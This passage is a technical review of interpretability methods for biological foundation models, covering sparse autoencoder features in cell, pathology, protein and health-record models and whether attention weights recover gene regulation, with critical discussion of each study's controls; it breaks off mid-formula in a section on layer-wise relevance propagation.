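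It is harder to prove that a model's predictions depend on a patient's race or sex than to prove that they depend on the scanner. A technician can scan the same slide on two machines and compare the predictions, but nobody can change a patient's race or sex and leave everything else the same. Researchers must either compare matched groups, which may differ in ways they did not measure, or remove the suspected direction from the model's embeddings. Removing the direction shows whether the predictions depend on it, but if it mixes sex with disease, this also removes some of the disease signal.

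Age causes this problem in brain scans, and *GeoSAE* (2026) addresses features that confound age with disease. Brain tissue shrinks with age, and it shrinks further in Alzheimer's disease, which is most common in old age. A feature that measures only age-related shrinkage will therefore be higher in a typical group of patients than in a younger healthy group. Comparing patients with healthy people of the same age removes that difference. Repeated scans of the same people are a stronger test, because a feature specific to the disease should change faster in those who develop it than in those who only grow older.

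## Splitting embeddings into named features with sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which can only find properties for which researchers already have labels, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to name the features. They hope each feature will correspond to one biological process, even where a single number in the embedding mixes several. The method comes from language model research, and researchers have since applied it to models of cells, tissue images, proteins and health records. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder in its search for signs of Alzheimer's disease in blood.

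### Why one number can carry many concepts

*Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual numbers in the embeddings of PLUTO, a pathology model that turns each tissue patch into 384 numbers. For each number, it compared patches with very high and very low values. Number 27 was higher when the cells were large, when they were not elongated and when the background was purple instead of red. Most of the other numbers also mixed properties of cells, tissue and stain.

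This is partly because training leaves the axes of an embedding free to rotate. A model may also represent more concepts than the embedding has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

Suppose that a model has only two numbers for three concepts: cell division, an interferon response and a lack of oxygen. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

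v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

A cell that is dividing, with neither of the other conditions, gets the embedding v₁. A later layer can recover the concepts by taking the dot product of the embedding with each direction, which gives 1 for division and −0.5 for the other two. If the layer then sets negative values to zero, the result is exactly right. For a dividing cell that also lacks oxygen, the embedding is v₁ + v₃ and the dot products are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so the layer recovers the right two concepts at half their strength. If all three conditions are present, the directions cancel and the embedding is (0, 0), the same as for a cell with none of them.

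Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. It also makes single numbers hard to interpret, since the first number in this example depends on all three concepts. Larger embeddings have room for far more directions. The largest Geneformer uses vectors of 1,152 numbers, which allow only 1,152 exactly perpendicular directions. But two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), so many thousands can fit with little overlap.

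### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. The common "TopK" version takes a vector x from inside the model, subtracts the average vector μ, and computes

a = TopK(W_enc(x − μ) + b),

x̂ = W_dec a + μ.

The first line is the encoder. It calculates one number for each feature in the dictionary, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction error,

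L = ‖x − x̂‖².

Le and colleagues used an older version that replaces the fixed k with a penalty, λΣ|aᵢ|, which pushes most of the numbers towards zero.

Nothing in the loss refers to biology, so researchers name each feature afterwards from the inputs on which it is most active. For tissue models they look at the top images, and for health records they list the top codes. For cell models they usually take the top genes and search databases for a known process that involves unusually many of them. If 200 of 10,000 genes belong to the set for cell division, 20 random genes would include 0.4 of them on average, so a feature with eight among its top 20 is very probably related to cell division.

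A feature with a convincing name may still differ from the variable that produced the data. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression*, Schuster (2024) tested the method on simulated data, where the true variables are known, and describes its successes and limitations. In real cells the true variables are unknown, so researchers have to rely on databases and experiments.

### The atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

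Kendiukhov trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as the model's vectors had dimensions, with k set to 32. The Geneformer data came from 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT data from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. Because both models compute a vector for each gene in each cell, a feature is active on particular genes in particular cells.

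The resulting atlas contains 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. On average, the features reconstructed 82% of the variance in Geneformer's vectors and 90% in scGPT's. Kendiukhov compared each feature's top 20 genes with five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. About 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features matched at least one entry. For example, a feature in Geneformer's first layer was most active on MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, all of which are involved in cell division.

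The size of the atlas is a poor measure of how many concepts the models represent. Geneformer has 18 layers, each with a dictionary of 4,608 features, for a total of 82,944. All but 419 of these were active at some point, so dictionaries twice as large would probably have produced an atlas nearly twice as large. Each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions, and Kendiukhov chose to make each dictionary four times that size. Kendiukhov writes that the model fits at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but this compares the features of all 18 layers with the dimensions of one.

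Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of the features are invisible to singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. But this comparison used only the 50 leading axes in each layer, and thousands of well-separated features cannot all lie close to 50 axes. Each feature is a direction, so a linear probe could still find it if labels were available.

The matches with known biology are more informative, but co-expression could explain them, since genes that work together in a process tend to be active in the same cells. Kendiukhov doesn't report two controls that would help show what Geneformer adds. One is to train sparse autoencoders on an untrained copy of the model. The other is to group genes by their correlations in the raw counts and look up those groups in the same databases. The second would be the tougher comparison, since biologists have long found known pathways by clustering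 genes this way.

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that in another cell model, AIDO.Cell, 64% of sparse autoencoder features matched a known process, compared with 34% of the model's original coordinates. Yanovsky (2026) gives the same two figures in a thesis journal, *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*, and also tried independent component analysis, a much older linear method. According to the entry *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), the processes that matched the independent components were about as specific as those that matched the sparse autoencoder features.

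The atlas also shows that Geneformer's features differ greatly from layer to layer. The share that matched known biology was 59% in the first layer, 45% in the ninth and 47% in the last. Only 2–3% of the features in a layer had a close match in the next one, so a reference to Geneformer's "cell-division feature" is ambiguous unless it names the layer.

Roughly half of the Geneformer features matched nothing in the databases. Kendiukhov found that nearly all of these unnamed features were active together with named ones, in groups with themes such as immune signalling or metabolism. This is weak evidence that the unnamed features have biological meaning. Each layer has only 6 to 12 groups, which together contain at least 96% of its features, so an unnamed feature could hardly avoid sharing a group with named ones, as Kendiukhov acknowledges.

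### Switching features off

For the ablation experiment on Geneformer, Kendiukhov chose 50 features with many database matches in layer 11, set each one to zero in 200 cells, and let the remaining layers run. The measure of specificity was

|average change in predictions for matching genes| / |average change for all other genes|.

The scores varied widely around the median of 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features scored above 2, and six scored above 10.

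A feature labelled as restraining cell differentiation had the highest score, 114.5. Switching it off changed the predictions for matching genes by 0.208 and for other genes by only 0.002, and dividing by such a small number gives a very large ratio. Switching off a feature for the mitotic spindle, which pulls chromosomes apart, changed the predictions for its matching genes by 2.799, more than 13 times as much. But this feature scored only 7.6, because switching it off also changed the predictions for other genes by 0.367.

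Kendiukhov named each feature after the genes on which it is most active, and switching off a feature directly alters the vectors only where it is active. The genes in the matching process would therefore tend to change more than others even if the feature's direction had no special meaning. A good control would subtract a random vector of the same length at the same positions. If switching off the feature changed the predictions much more than this control did, that would be better evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

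In scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98, and none of the 50 features scored above 2. This result is very weak evidence about scGPT, because Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' expression values and entered 1.0 for every gene instead. The inputs were therefore unlike any cells in the model's training data, and its features may not have been active on their usual genes.

Choosing well-annotated features also raises the measured agreement with known biology. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, switched off 120 features, one at a time, and recorded which features in later layers changed. In the main Geneformer experiment, 52% of the resulting links joined features that shared a database label, compared with 8.5% expected by chance. But Kendiukhov had selected the features to switch off for their annotations.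 When they were selected at random, the figure was 22% in one run and 26% in another, still about three times the chance rate.

Selecting named features can also leave out the ones that most affect the model's computation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer and found about 1.39 million links. In a blog post about this work, *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, Kendiukhov says eight of the 20 most connected features matched nothing in the databases. They may represent unknown biology or be computational devices with no counterpart in a cell.

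### Testing features with silenced genes

Switching off a feature changes only the model. The most important test in the atlas instead uses cells that experimenters had altered with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which silences a chosen gene by blocking its transcription into RNA. Kendiukhov selected 100 silenced genes from a large published experiment on K562 cells. Of these, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, and the TRRUST database lists their known targets.

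If Geneformer has learned which genes a transcription factor controls, silencing the factor should change the features that represent those genes. To test this, Kendiukhov ran 20 cells for each silenced gene through Geneformer and looked for features in layer 11 that were more or less active than in untreated cells. For each transcription factor, he then checked whether the top genes of the changed features included more of the factor's known targets than expected by chance.

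Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features matched known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors (6%), below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 17%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

K562 is a single cell line, so Kendiukhov trained new sparse autoencoders on a mixture of K562 and the immune, kidney and lung cells. The count rose to five of 48. None of the five was among the original three, which suggests that many of these matches are due to chance.

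Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck, because it has learned co-expression but very little about regulation. A companion study of attention weights, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, points to the same conclusion. This may well be right, but the silencing test could also fail for other reasons.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with raw expression. The model received the silenced cells' altered gene counts, so any effect on a factor's targets was already in the input. If the known targets of most factors barely change in K562 cells, or if 20 cells are too few to reveal the change, no model could pass the test. Running the same test on the gene counts would settle this. If the counts passed for, say, 25 factors and the features for three, the model or the sparse autoencoder must have lost the information.

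The threshold for counting a feature as changed is also high. On average, silencing a gene changed 2.5 features, which together have about 50 top genes. A factor could slightly change dozens of features without any of them crossing the threshold.

Kendiukhov notes that the list of targets is also incomplete. In the later study of links between features, Kendiukhov converted the links into pairs of genes and compared them with TRRUST and with ChIP-seq data, which record where transcription factors bind to DNA. The pairs appeared in TRRUST only 1.12 times as often as chance would predict, but 2.06 times as often in the ChIP-seq data, so the choice of list affects the result considerably. However, the ChIP-seq data include 37.5% of all possible pairs, and a factor can bind near a gene without controlling it. Highly active genes also tend to have accessible DNA that many factors can bind, so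 a model that mostly linked active genes to one another would do well on this comparison too.

Kendiukhov also tested whether the links predict the direction in which a gene changes after silencing. In RPE1, a line of non-cancerous eye cells, the predictions were correct 56.40% of the time. Most predictions and most real changes were downward, so the two would often agree by chance. For example, if 85% of predictions and 55% of real changes are downward, they will agree 0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 54% of the time even if they are unrelated. The corresponding chance rate for RPE1 was 56.05%, so the predictions beat chance by 0.35 percentage points in RPE1, and by 0.03 points in K562.

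Kendiukhov considers the results for pairs with ChIP-seq support more encouraging, since the advantage there was 0.89 points in K562 and 1.03 in RPE1. But there were only 3,545 such pairs for K562 and 5,009 for RPE1, so the standard errors are about 0.8 and 0.7 points, and both advantages could easily be noise. Together, the two studies therefore make a stronger case that Geneformer's features lack information about gene regulation than the three-in-48 result does alone.

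### Expert labels and steered T cells

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to whole-cell embeddings from scGPT and scVI instead of gene vectors, using hundreds of thousands of immune cells. To find the genes behind a feature, they took a cell in which the feature was active and looked for the most similar cells in which it was not. They then replaced one gene's value at a time with the value from a similar cell and measured how far the feature's activity fell. This identifies the genes that affect the feature, whereas many of the genes that differ between the two groups of cells may have no effect on it.

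An immunologist reviewed the results without knowing which items were features and which were the model's original coordinates, and could interpret more of the features than of the coordinates. A separate comparison with a database of biological processes gave the same ranking. Neither method yielded an interpretation for nearly half of the features. The exact proportions are uncertain because the study involved one expert and 20 random features from each model.

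The features kept most of the information in scGPT's embeddings. A simple classifier predicted cell type with 86% accuracy from the features and 87% from the original embedding. For the three phases of the cell cycle, accuracy was 49% from the features and 48% from the embedding. The phase labels came from a scoring tool that uses the cells' own gene activity, so the raw data contained this information. The low accuracy suggests that the phase is hard to recover from a weighted sum of the values in scGPT's embedding, and that a sparse autoencoder trained to copy the embedding does not make it easier.

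Features can also represent technical differences between laboratories. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports both biological and technical signals in the features of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, and finds that altering some features reduces unwanted technical effects in the models' output. An earlier version of the study, on scGPT and scFoundation, found that the features often do not represent a cell type the same way across studies. A feature named after a cell type may therefore represent that cell type as one laboratory measured it.

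Steering means changing a feature to push the model's output in a chosen direction. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity* reports that raising and lowering a viral-defence feature in AIDO.Cell caused opposite changes in predicted gene activity. The paper also describes an attempt to turn CD4 T cells, which mainly help other immune cells, into CD8 T cells, which kill infected cells. An algorithm chose a small set of features to strengthen or weaken so that the embeddings of CD4 cells would move towards the average CD8 embedding.

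In Yanovsky's *Steering cell identity* (2026), 931 of 1,144 CD4 cells (81%) moved closer to the CD8 average, though most moved only slightly. Among genes that are more active in CD8 cells, 70% changed in the right direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But CD8A and CD8B, the genes for the protein that defines a CD8 cell, hardly changed.

*Latent vs. expression objective* (2026) repeats the exercise but changes the goal to making the predicted gene activity resemble that of CD8 cells. This succeeded for the most important genes, but 83% of the cells then moved further from the CD8 average in the embedding. If the distance between embeddings measured how much two cells differ in state, making gene activity more like that of CD8 cells should also have moved the cells closer to that average. Yanovsky concludes that researchers should not use similarity in the embedding as a substitute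 for similarity in gene activity.

A feature could still represent regulation if steering it at a transcription factor's position affected the factor's targets more than steering it at a target's position affected the factor. *Probing regulatory logic* (2026) tests this on a feature whose top genes include the transcription factor TBX21 and several of its targets. The effects were about equal in both directions, which is what a group of co-expressed genes would produce, but the test covered only one transcription factor and three targets.

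Kendiukhov's steering of Geneformer has a similar limit. In the blog post, Kendiukhov reports that strengthening last-layer features moved a cell's embedding towards maturity, while strengthening early-layer features moved it away, and describes this as close to validating the idea of a "virtual cell". The experiment shows that these features affect the model's representation of the cell's maturity, but nobody changed a real cell to see whether it would mature.

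### Features in tissue images

Features are easier to interpret in pathology than in cell biology, because pathologists can look at the images that activate them. Le and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on PLUTO's embeddings of 665,090 patches of breast, lung and prostate tissue. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as each embedding has numbers. They found features for red blood cells, mucus, densely packed immune cells and poorly differentiated cancer. Other features responded to geometry, such as vertical or diagonal fibres, and some to blur, red stain, cutting damage and surgical ink.

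If technical artefacts such as ink and blur have their own features, researchers can check whether a prediction depends on those features or remove them from the embedding. But the separation may be incomplete, since a tumour feature could still respond more strongly to slides from one scanner than another.

Le and colleagues named each feature from the 16 images that activated it most strongly, or about 0.002% of the patches. A feature may have a clear meaning at the top of its range and a different one, or none, at ordinary levels. Comparing features with cell counts is a better check because it covers the whole range. A later version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, reports strong correlations between single features and the number of cells of particular types. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation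 model using sparse autoencoders* includes plasma cells and lymphocytes among these types. It also reports that a comparison model without the pathology training did not have these features, so the correlations seem to depend on what PLUTO learned, and not just on the images or the sparse autoencoder.

A feature that counts lymphocytes still only describes the slide. It could help test a mechanism, for instance by measuring whether a drug draws lymphocytes into a tumour, but it contains no information about what drew them there.

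### Why protein features match physical structure more closely

Some of the clearest successes of sparse autoencoders have come from protein language models, which learn to fill in a protein's missing amino acids much as Geneformer learns to fill in missing genes. In their review of earlier work, Claye and colleagues note that Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM found features for binding sites and recurring structural patterns. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues also report interpretable features in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025).

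One likely reason is that a protein's sequence largely determines its folded shape, so the model's input contains most of the information needed to work it out. But a cell's RNA counts omit much of what controls its genes.

Patterns in protein sequences also have more direct physical causes than patterns in gene expression. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one may damage the protein unless the other changes as well, so the two tend to vary together across species. An enormous number of altered proteins have arisen during evolution, and natural selection has removed the ones that failed. Two genes can be co-expressed without any such contact. However, not every pattern in a protein family reflects its structure, because related species also share sequences through common ancestry.

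Protein features and Geneformer's features are also judged by different standards. Researchers can check a protein feature against known binding sites, one amino acid at a time. This tests what a part of the protein is. Geneformer's features do fairly well on the equivalent test, comparison with databases, but fail tests based on what happens after researchers silence a gene. A fair comparison would require mutating the amino acids on which a protein feature is active and checking whether the protein loses the function in the feature's name.

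*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* uses the InterPLM design to study nanobodies (small antibody fragments). It expands the 320 numbers for each amino acid into 10,240 possible features. The protein language model had already been fine-tuned to predict the temperature at which a nanobody unfolds, so some of the features may reflect that task more than general facts about proteins.

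### Features in health records

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to FlatASCEND, a small model with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's record and when it will happen. Each event is a code for a diagnosis, a drug or a test result, and the code for a test result includes how high it was. The autoencoders expanded the model's 384 numbers into 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time. The study used outpatient records from the INSPECT data set and intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV and eICU.

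Features became broader in deeper layers. In the INSPECT data, each feature in the input layer was active on 2.9 kinds of code on average, and 46% responded to just one. In layer 6, the average was 29.9, and fewer than 1% responded to just one.

Two features from layer 6 are examples of these combinations. One was most active on very high levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and also on high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other single feature. The other was active on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which are used to sedate patients on ventilators.

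The troponin feature could reflect the patient's condition, though doctors order the test mainly when they suspect heart damage. The sedation feature clearly reflects treatment. It might indicate that a patient is severely ill, but it would change if a hospital changed its preferred sedatives, even if the patients' lungs stayed the same.

Sainsbury and colleagues then compared how well simple classifiers predicted death from the sparse features, the original embedding, and a plain count of each code. The table gives the AUROC for each.

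| Data | Records used | Sparse features | Original embedding | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV | Whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU | Whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| INSPECT | Whole record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

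The sparse features seem to predict death almost perfectly when they are computed from the whole record, but the end of a record can contain orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment. A feature that detects such an order predicts death very well but is useless as a warning, because the order already shows that the patient is dying. When Sainsbury and colleagues removed the later records, the original embedding predicted death better than the sparse features in all three data sets. On MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, even counting codes did better than the sparse features. The INSPECT comparison includes only 41 deaths, so its figures are imprecise, and on eICU the gap between the sparse features and the embedding is too small to be meaningful.

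The sparse features were also much worse at predicting length of stay, explaining 13% of its variance in INSPECT compared with 67% for the original embedding. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that the features preserve distinct events and lose gradual quantities. When they allowed 128 active features instead of 16, the predictions became worse than guessing the average, which they take as support for this view. Overfitting may be a better explanation. A richer set of features should contain more information about length of stay, but a regression with 3,072 inputs can easily fit noise.

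Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether the features affect the model's output using the example of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Doctors monitor it with a test called the INR, which rises as clotting slows. FlatASCEND had learned to generate higher INR values for patients on warfarin, with an effect of 0.052 on the study's scale. If the model uses the features for high INR values to produce this effect, switching them off should weaken it.

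The usual way to switch off a feature replaces the model's vector with the sparse autoencoder's imperfect copy, which adds noise everywhere. Sainsbury and colleagues instead added only the difference that the change makes:

x′ = x + W_dec(a ⊙ m) − W_dec a,

where m is 0 for the features to be switched off and 1 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If m is 1 throughout, x does not change at all. This reduced the noise about 86-fold.

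Even so, the result was inconclusive. In three of four experiments, the INR features had a larger effect than the average of randomly chosen sets of the same size. But some random sets had effects at least as large, and in one experiment the INR features and the random sets had opposite effects on average. In the experiment with the strongest effect, weakening the INR features lowered the warfarin effect by 0.140, and weakening random features lowered it by 0.055 on average. Even the average drop from random features exceeds the original warfarin effect of 0.052, so the intervention was too disruptive to isolate one association.

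The effect of changing features may also depend heavily on the model. Sainsbury and colleagues cite work by Modi on two large language models that read discharge notes. Changing features improved MedGemma's performance and worsened OpenBioLLM's on the same task.

### Features that change when the dictionary is retrained

Sainsbury and colleagues also trained the sparse autoencoder three times on the INSPECT data from different random starting points. They paired features across runs and counted a pair as the same if the cosine between their directions was above 0.7. Only 21% of the features in layer 6 reappeared in all the runs, compared with 42% in the input layer, where many features detect a single code. They cite 30% for sparse autoencoders trained on language models.

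This is far more agreement than chance would produce, because random directions in 384 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.05. The stable features must therefore reflect something real about FlatASCEND. But about four in five features depend on the random start, and nobody has shown whether the troponin and sedation features are among them. Those features come from MIMIC-IV, where Sainsbury and colleagues did not measure stability.

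An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Suppose one run produces one feature for T cells and one for the interferon response, while a second run produces one for T cells responding to interferon and one for all other T cells. Both dictionaries may describe the data well, and a biologist could name every feature. But they divide the cells differently, and the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either. Calling a feature a biological variable implies that the division exists in the cells, and a division that appears in only one run is poor evidence for that.

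The standard measure may also understate the agreement between runs because it compares the features' directions, and two features with different directions might still be active in the same patients. Comparing their activity patient by patient would reveal this. Claye and colleagues found a similar case when they trained sparse autoencoders on two collections of immune cells. The two features in one matched pair had none of their ten most important genes in common, but those genes came from the same family. Features from scVI matched better than those from scGPT, perhaps because the two collections shared only 250 of scGPT's input genes.

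The FlatASCEND comparison retrained only the dictionary, which is a fairly easy test of whether features reappear. It does not show whether equivalent features would appear in a retrained model or in another hospital's data. Kendiukhov's comparison of Geneformer and scGPT is a somewhat harder test. Links between the same two biological processes, such as DNA damage and DNA replication, appeared in both models about 10.6 times as often as chance would predict. But both models learned from large collections of human cells, so they would be expected to find the same co-expression patterns.

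A feature that reappears in every training run isn't necessarily biological, since a scanner's colour balance could produce one. Even a feature that doesn't reappear can suggest something worth measuring. Goodfire's features led it to the length of DNA fragments, which anyone can calculate without a sparse autoencoder. Researchers could similarly use the troponin feature to write a rule based on troponin and white-cell counts, which would keep its meaning if the dictionary were retrained, and test that rule at another hospital.

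## Whether attention and attribution recover known gene regulation

Many researchers have looked for gene regulation in a model's attention weights, because these weights connect pairs of genes, as regulation does. Each attention head in a transformer computes a weight for every pair of genes i and j in a cell:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d).

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the head calculates from the current vectors of genes i and j. The sum runs over all the genes in the cell, so the weights for gene i add up to 1. The head then updates gene i's vector with Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the "value" vector vⱼ carries information from gene j.

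The attention weights form a table with a row and a column for each gene. The weight from A to B can differ from the weight from B to A, so the table resembles a directed regulatory network. Reading it as one assumes that a model that has learned that A controls B will give the pair a high weight. *Foundation models in omics research*, a survey from August 2026, still presents attention weights as a way to infer regulatory networks. *scPRINT* gets a single network from Geneformer by averaging the weights of all the heads in each cell, then averaging across cells.

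Even if a model had learned which genes regulate which, as well as which are expressed together, its attention weights might not show it, because a weight doesn't measure how much a gene contributes to the output. For example, a head might give gene A a weight of 0.8 and gene C a weight of 0.2, but at a weight of 1, A's value vector would raise the final prediction by 0.1 and C's would raise it by 2. A then contributes 0.08 and C contributes 0.4, five times as much. In deeper layers, the vector at A's position also contains information from other genes, so even a large contribution from that position may not come from A.

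Attention can even rank genes in roughly the wrong order. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* examined a graph-based model of gene activity in blood and found that genes with more attention tended to score lower on measures of how much the predictions depended on them (correlations as low as −0.57). Several of the genes with the most attention correlated with markers of many unrelated blood cell types, so attention may have reflected some broad technical difference between samples. The cohort was small, and the model was not a foundation model.

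### Attention against simple properties of genes

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports 37 analyses of scGPT and Geneformer. A revised version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, appeared in *BMC Genomics* in July 2026. Both versions list 153 statistical tests, but 58 of these are effect sizes and intervals that test no hypothesis. Of the other 95, 63 remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

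The main experiment used CRISPRi data from K562 leukaemia cells. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the attention between them and that gene in untreated cells, then checked whether the genes whose activity changed after the silencing were near the top. Attention in layer 13 of Geneformer had an AUROC of 0.704. Correlation between the genes' activity in the same cells did about as well, at 0.703.

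Both did much worse than Kendiukhov's ranking of genes solely by how much their activity varied between untreated cells, which scored 0.881. This ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenters silenced, so it cannot contain any information about which gene controls which. It works because changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others.

A harder test is whether attention improves a prediction that already uses the average and variance of each gene's activity and the share of cells in which sequencing failed to detect it. Kendiukhov trained a simple classifier on these three properties. The K562 data gave 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and a possible target. The table also shows results for RPE1 cells.

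| Basis for predicting which genes change | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in Geneformer | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation of activity | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the possible target | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to the three properties | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Attention added nothing in either cell line. In K562, it also added nothing when Kendiukhov tested the classifier on genes absent from training or replaced it with a more flexible one.

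Kendiukhov also matched each affected gene with unaffected genes that had similar values for the three properties. Attention still separated the two groups slightly (0.609), but again it did not improve a classifier that used those properties. If the groups had been alike in all three, attention should have improved the classifier, so the matching was probably imperfect.

In a blog post, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov argues that attention cannot merely copy co-expression, because which of the two performs better depends on the experiment. Attention beat correlation in RPE1 cells, for example, but did worse in K562 cells when experimenters activated genes instead of silencing them (0.55 against 0.65). This suggests that attention contains information beyond co-expression, but that information need not be about regulation. In RPE1, attention's advantage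 disappeared once the classifier had the three gene properties, so attention may just reflect those properties better than correlation does.

### Does attention recover any known links?

A model that fails to predict which genes change expression when a regulator's level falls may still encode direct regulatory links. The cell may compensate for the fall, so that a true target hardly changes, while genes several steps away may change a lot. The journal version therefore treats predicting changes and recovering known links separately, and its conclusion is milder than the preprint's.

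Attention recovers some known regulatory links. Kendiukhov took nine transcription factors, each with at least four suitable targets in the TRRUST database, and measured whether attention ranked those targets above other genes. In Geneformer's last layer, the average AUROC was 0.672 (95% confidence interval 0.610 to 0.745), and all nine factors scored above chance.

The signal also seems to differ by layer. Physical interactions between proteins were easiest to recover from the first layer (0.64), and links from transcription factors to their targets from layer 15 (0.75). When Kendiukhov removed the part of the attention scores that correlation between the two genes could explain, 97% of the layer-15 signal remained. This result fits poorly with the preprint's title, which says that attention captures co-expression.

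However, much of attention's apparent recovery of known regulation may come from a tendency to favour certain kinds of genes, which also have many entries in TRRUST. When Kendiukhov removed the part of the K562 scores that the expression properties of individual genes could explain, attention's AUROC for known links fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three-quarters of the signal above chance. The AUROC for correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

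Kendiukhov also proposes improving the recovery of links by grouping cells with similar embeddings, scoring each pair of genes within each group, and keeping the highest score. This helps when a link is active in only one type of cell, because averaging over all the cells would dilute it. On brain data, recovery of TRRUST links improved by up to 1.85 times, and random groups gave no such benefit. But the published algorithm scores pairs by their correlation within each group, so the improvement is evidence that the embeddings group cells sensibly and provides little evidence about attention.

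The journal version adds a simulation with 300 genes and 20 transcription factors to check that the main experiment could detect a real signal. Scores for pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, and the gain almost disappeared when Kendiukhov shuffled the true targets, so the test isn't completely insensitive. But Kendiukhov had rescaled the simulated genes so that variance had no predictive value. In real cells, variance is an excellent predictor, and the simulation doesn't show whether the test would detect the small improvement that a weak regulatory signal could add.

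### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

Averaging over heads could hide a few that specialise in regulation. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each recovered TRRUST links, switched off the best ones, and repeated the K562 test. The score was 0.704 with all heads active, 0.703 without the top 20 and 0.701 without the top 50, and neither drop was statistically significant. Switching off 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but clear drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

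The design has a flaw that could produce this pattern by itself. The experiment measured how well the remaining attention weights ranked the genes affected by silencing a gene, and did not test Geneformer's predictions of the effect. The starting score of 0.704 is the score for layer 13, so Kendiukhov appears to have taken the weights from that layer throughout. If so, switching off a head in a later layer could not change the result, because information flows only forwards through the network.

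This would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward block in layers 13 to 15, left the score exactly unchanged. It could also explain the advantage of random heads. Layers are numbered from 0, so about 14 of 20 random heads would come before layer 13, while the heads that best match TRRUST are probably concentrated in later layers.

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions affected the model. Switching off the top-ranked heads changed Geneformer's final output 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads. But the final output comes after all the layers, so this check would succeed even if the weights in layer 13 had not changed. A better experiment would be to fine-tune the model to predict responses to silencing, switch off the same heads, and measure how much accuracy drops.

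The journal version adds a similar experiment on scGPT that measures the recovery of TRRUST links. Switching off the 20 best of its 96 heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067, respectively. The random results varied so much that none of these differences is convincing. The experiment gives no sign of a small set of specialised heads, but with 100 cells per tissue it could easily have missed one.

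### Tracing a prediction back to genes

Attribution methods start from a particular output and calculate how much each input contributed to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does this by passing the output's value backwards through the network. If unit k in one layer receives zₖ = Σⱼ xⱼwⱼₖ from the layer before, the basic rule gives unit j the relevance

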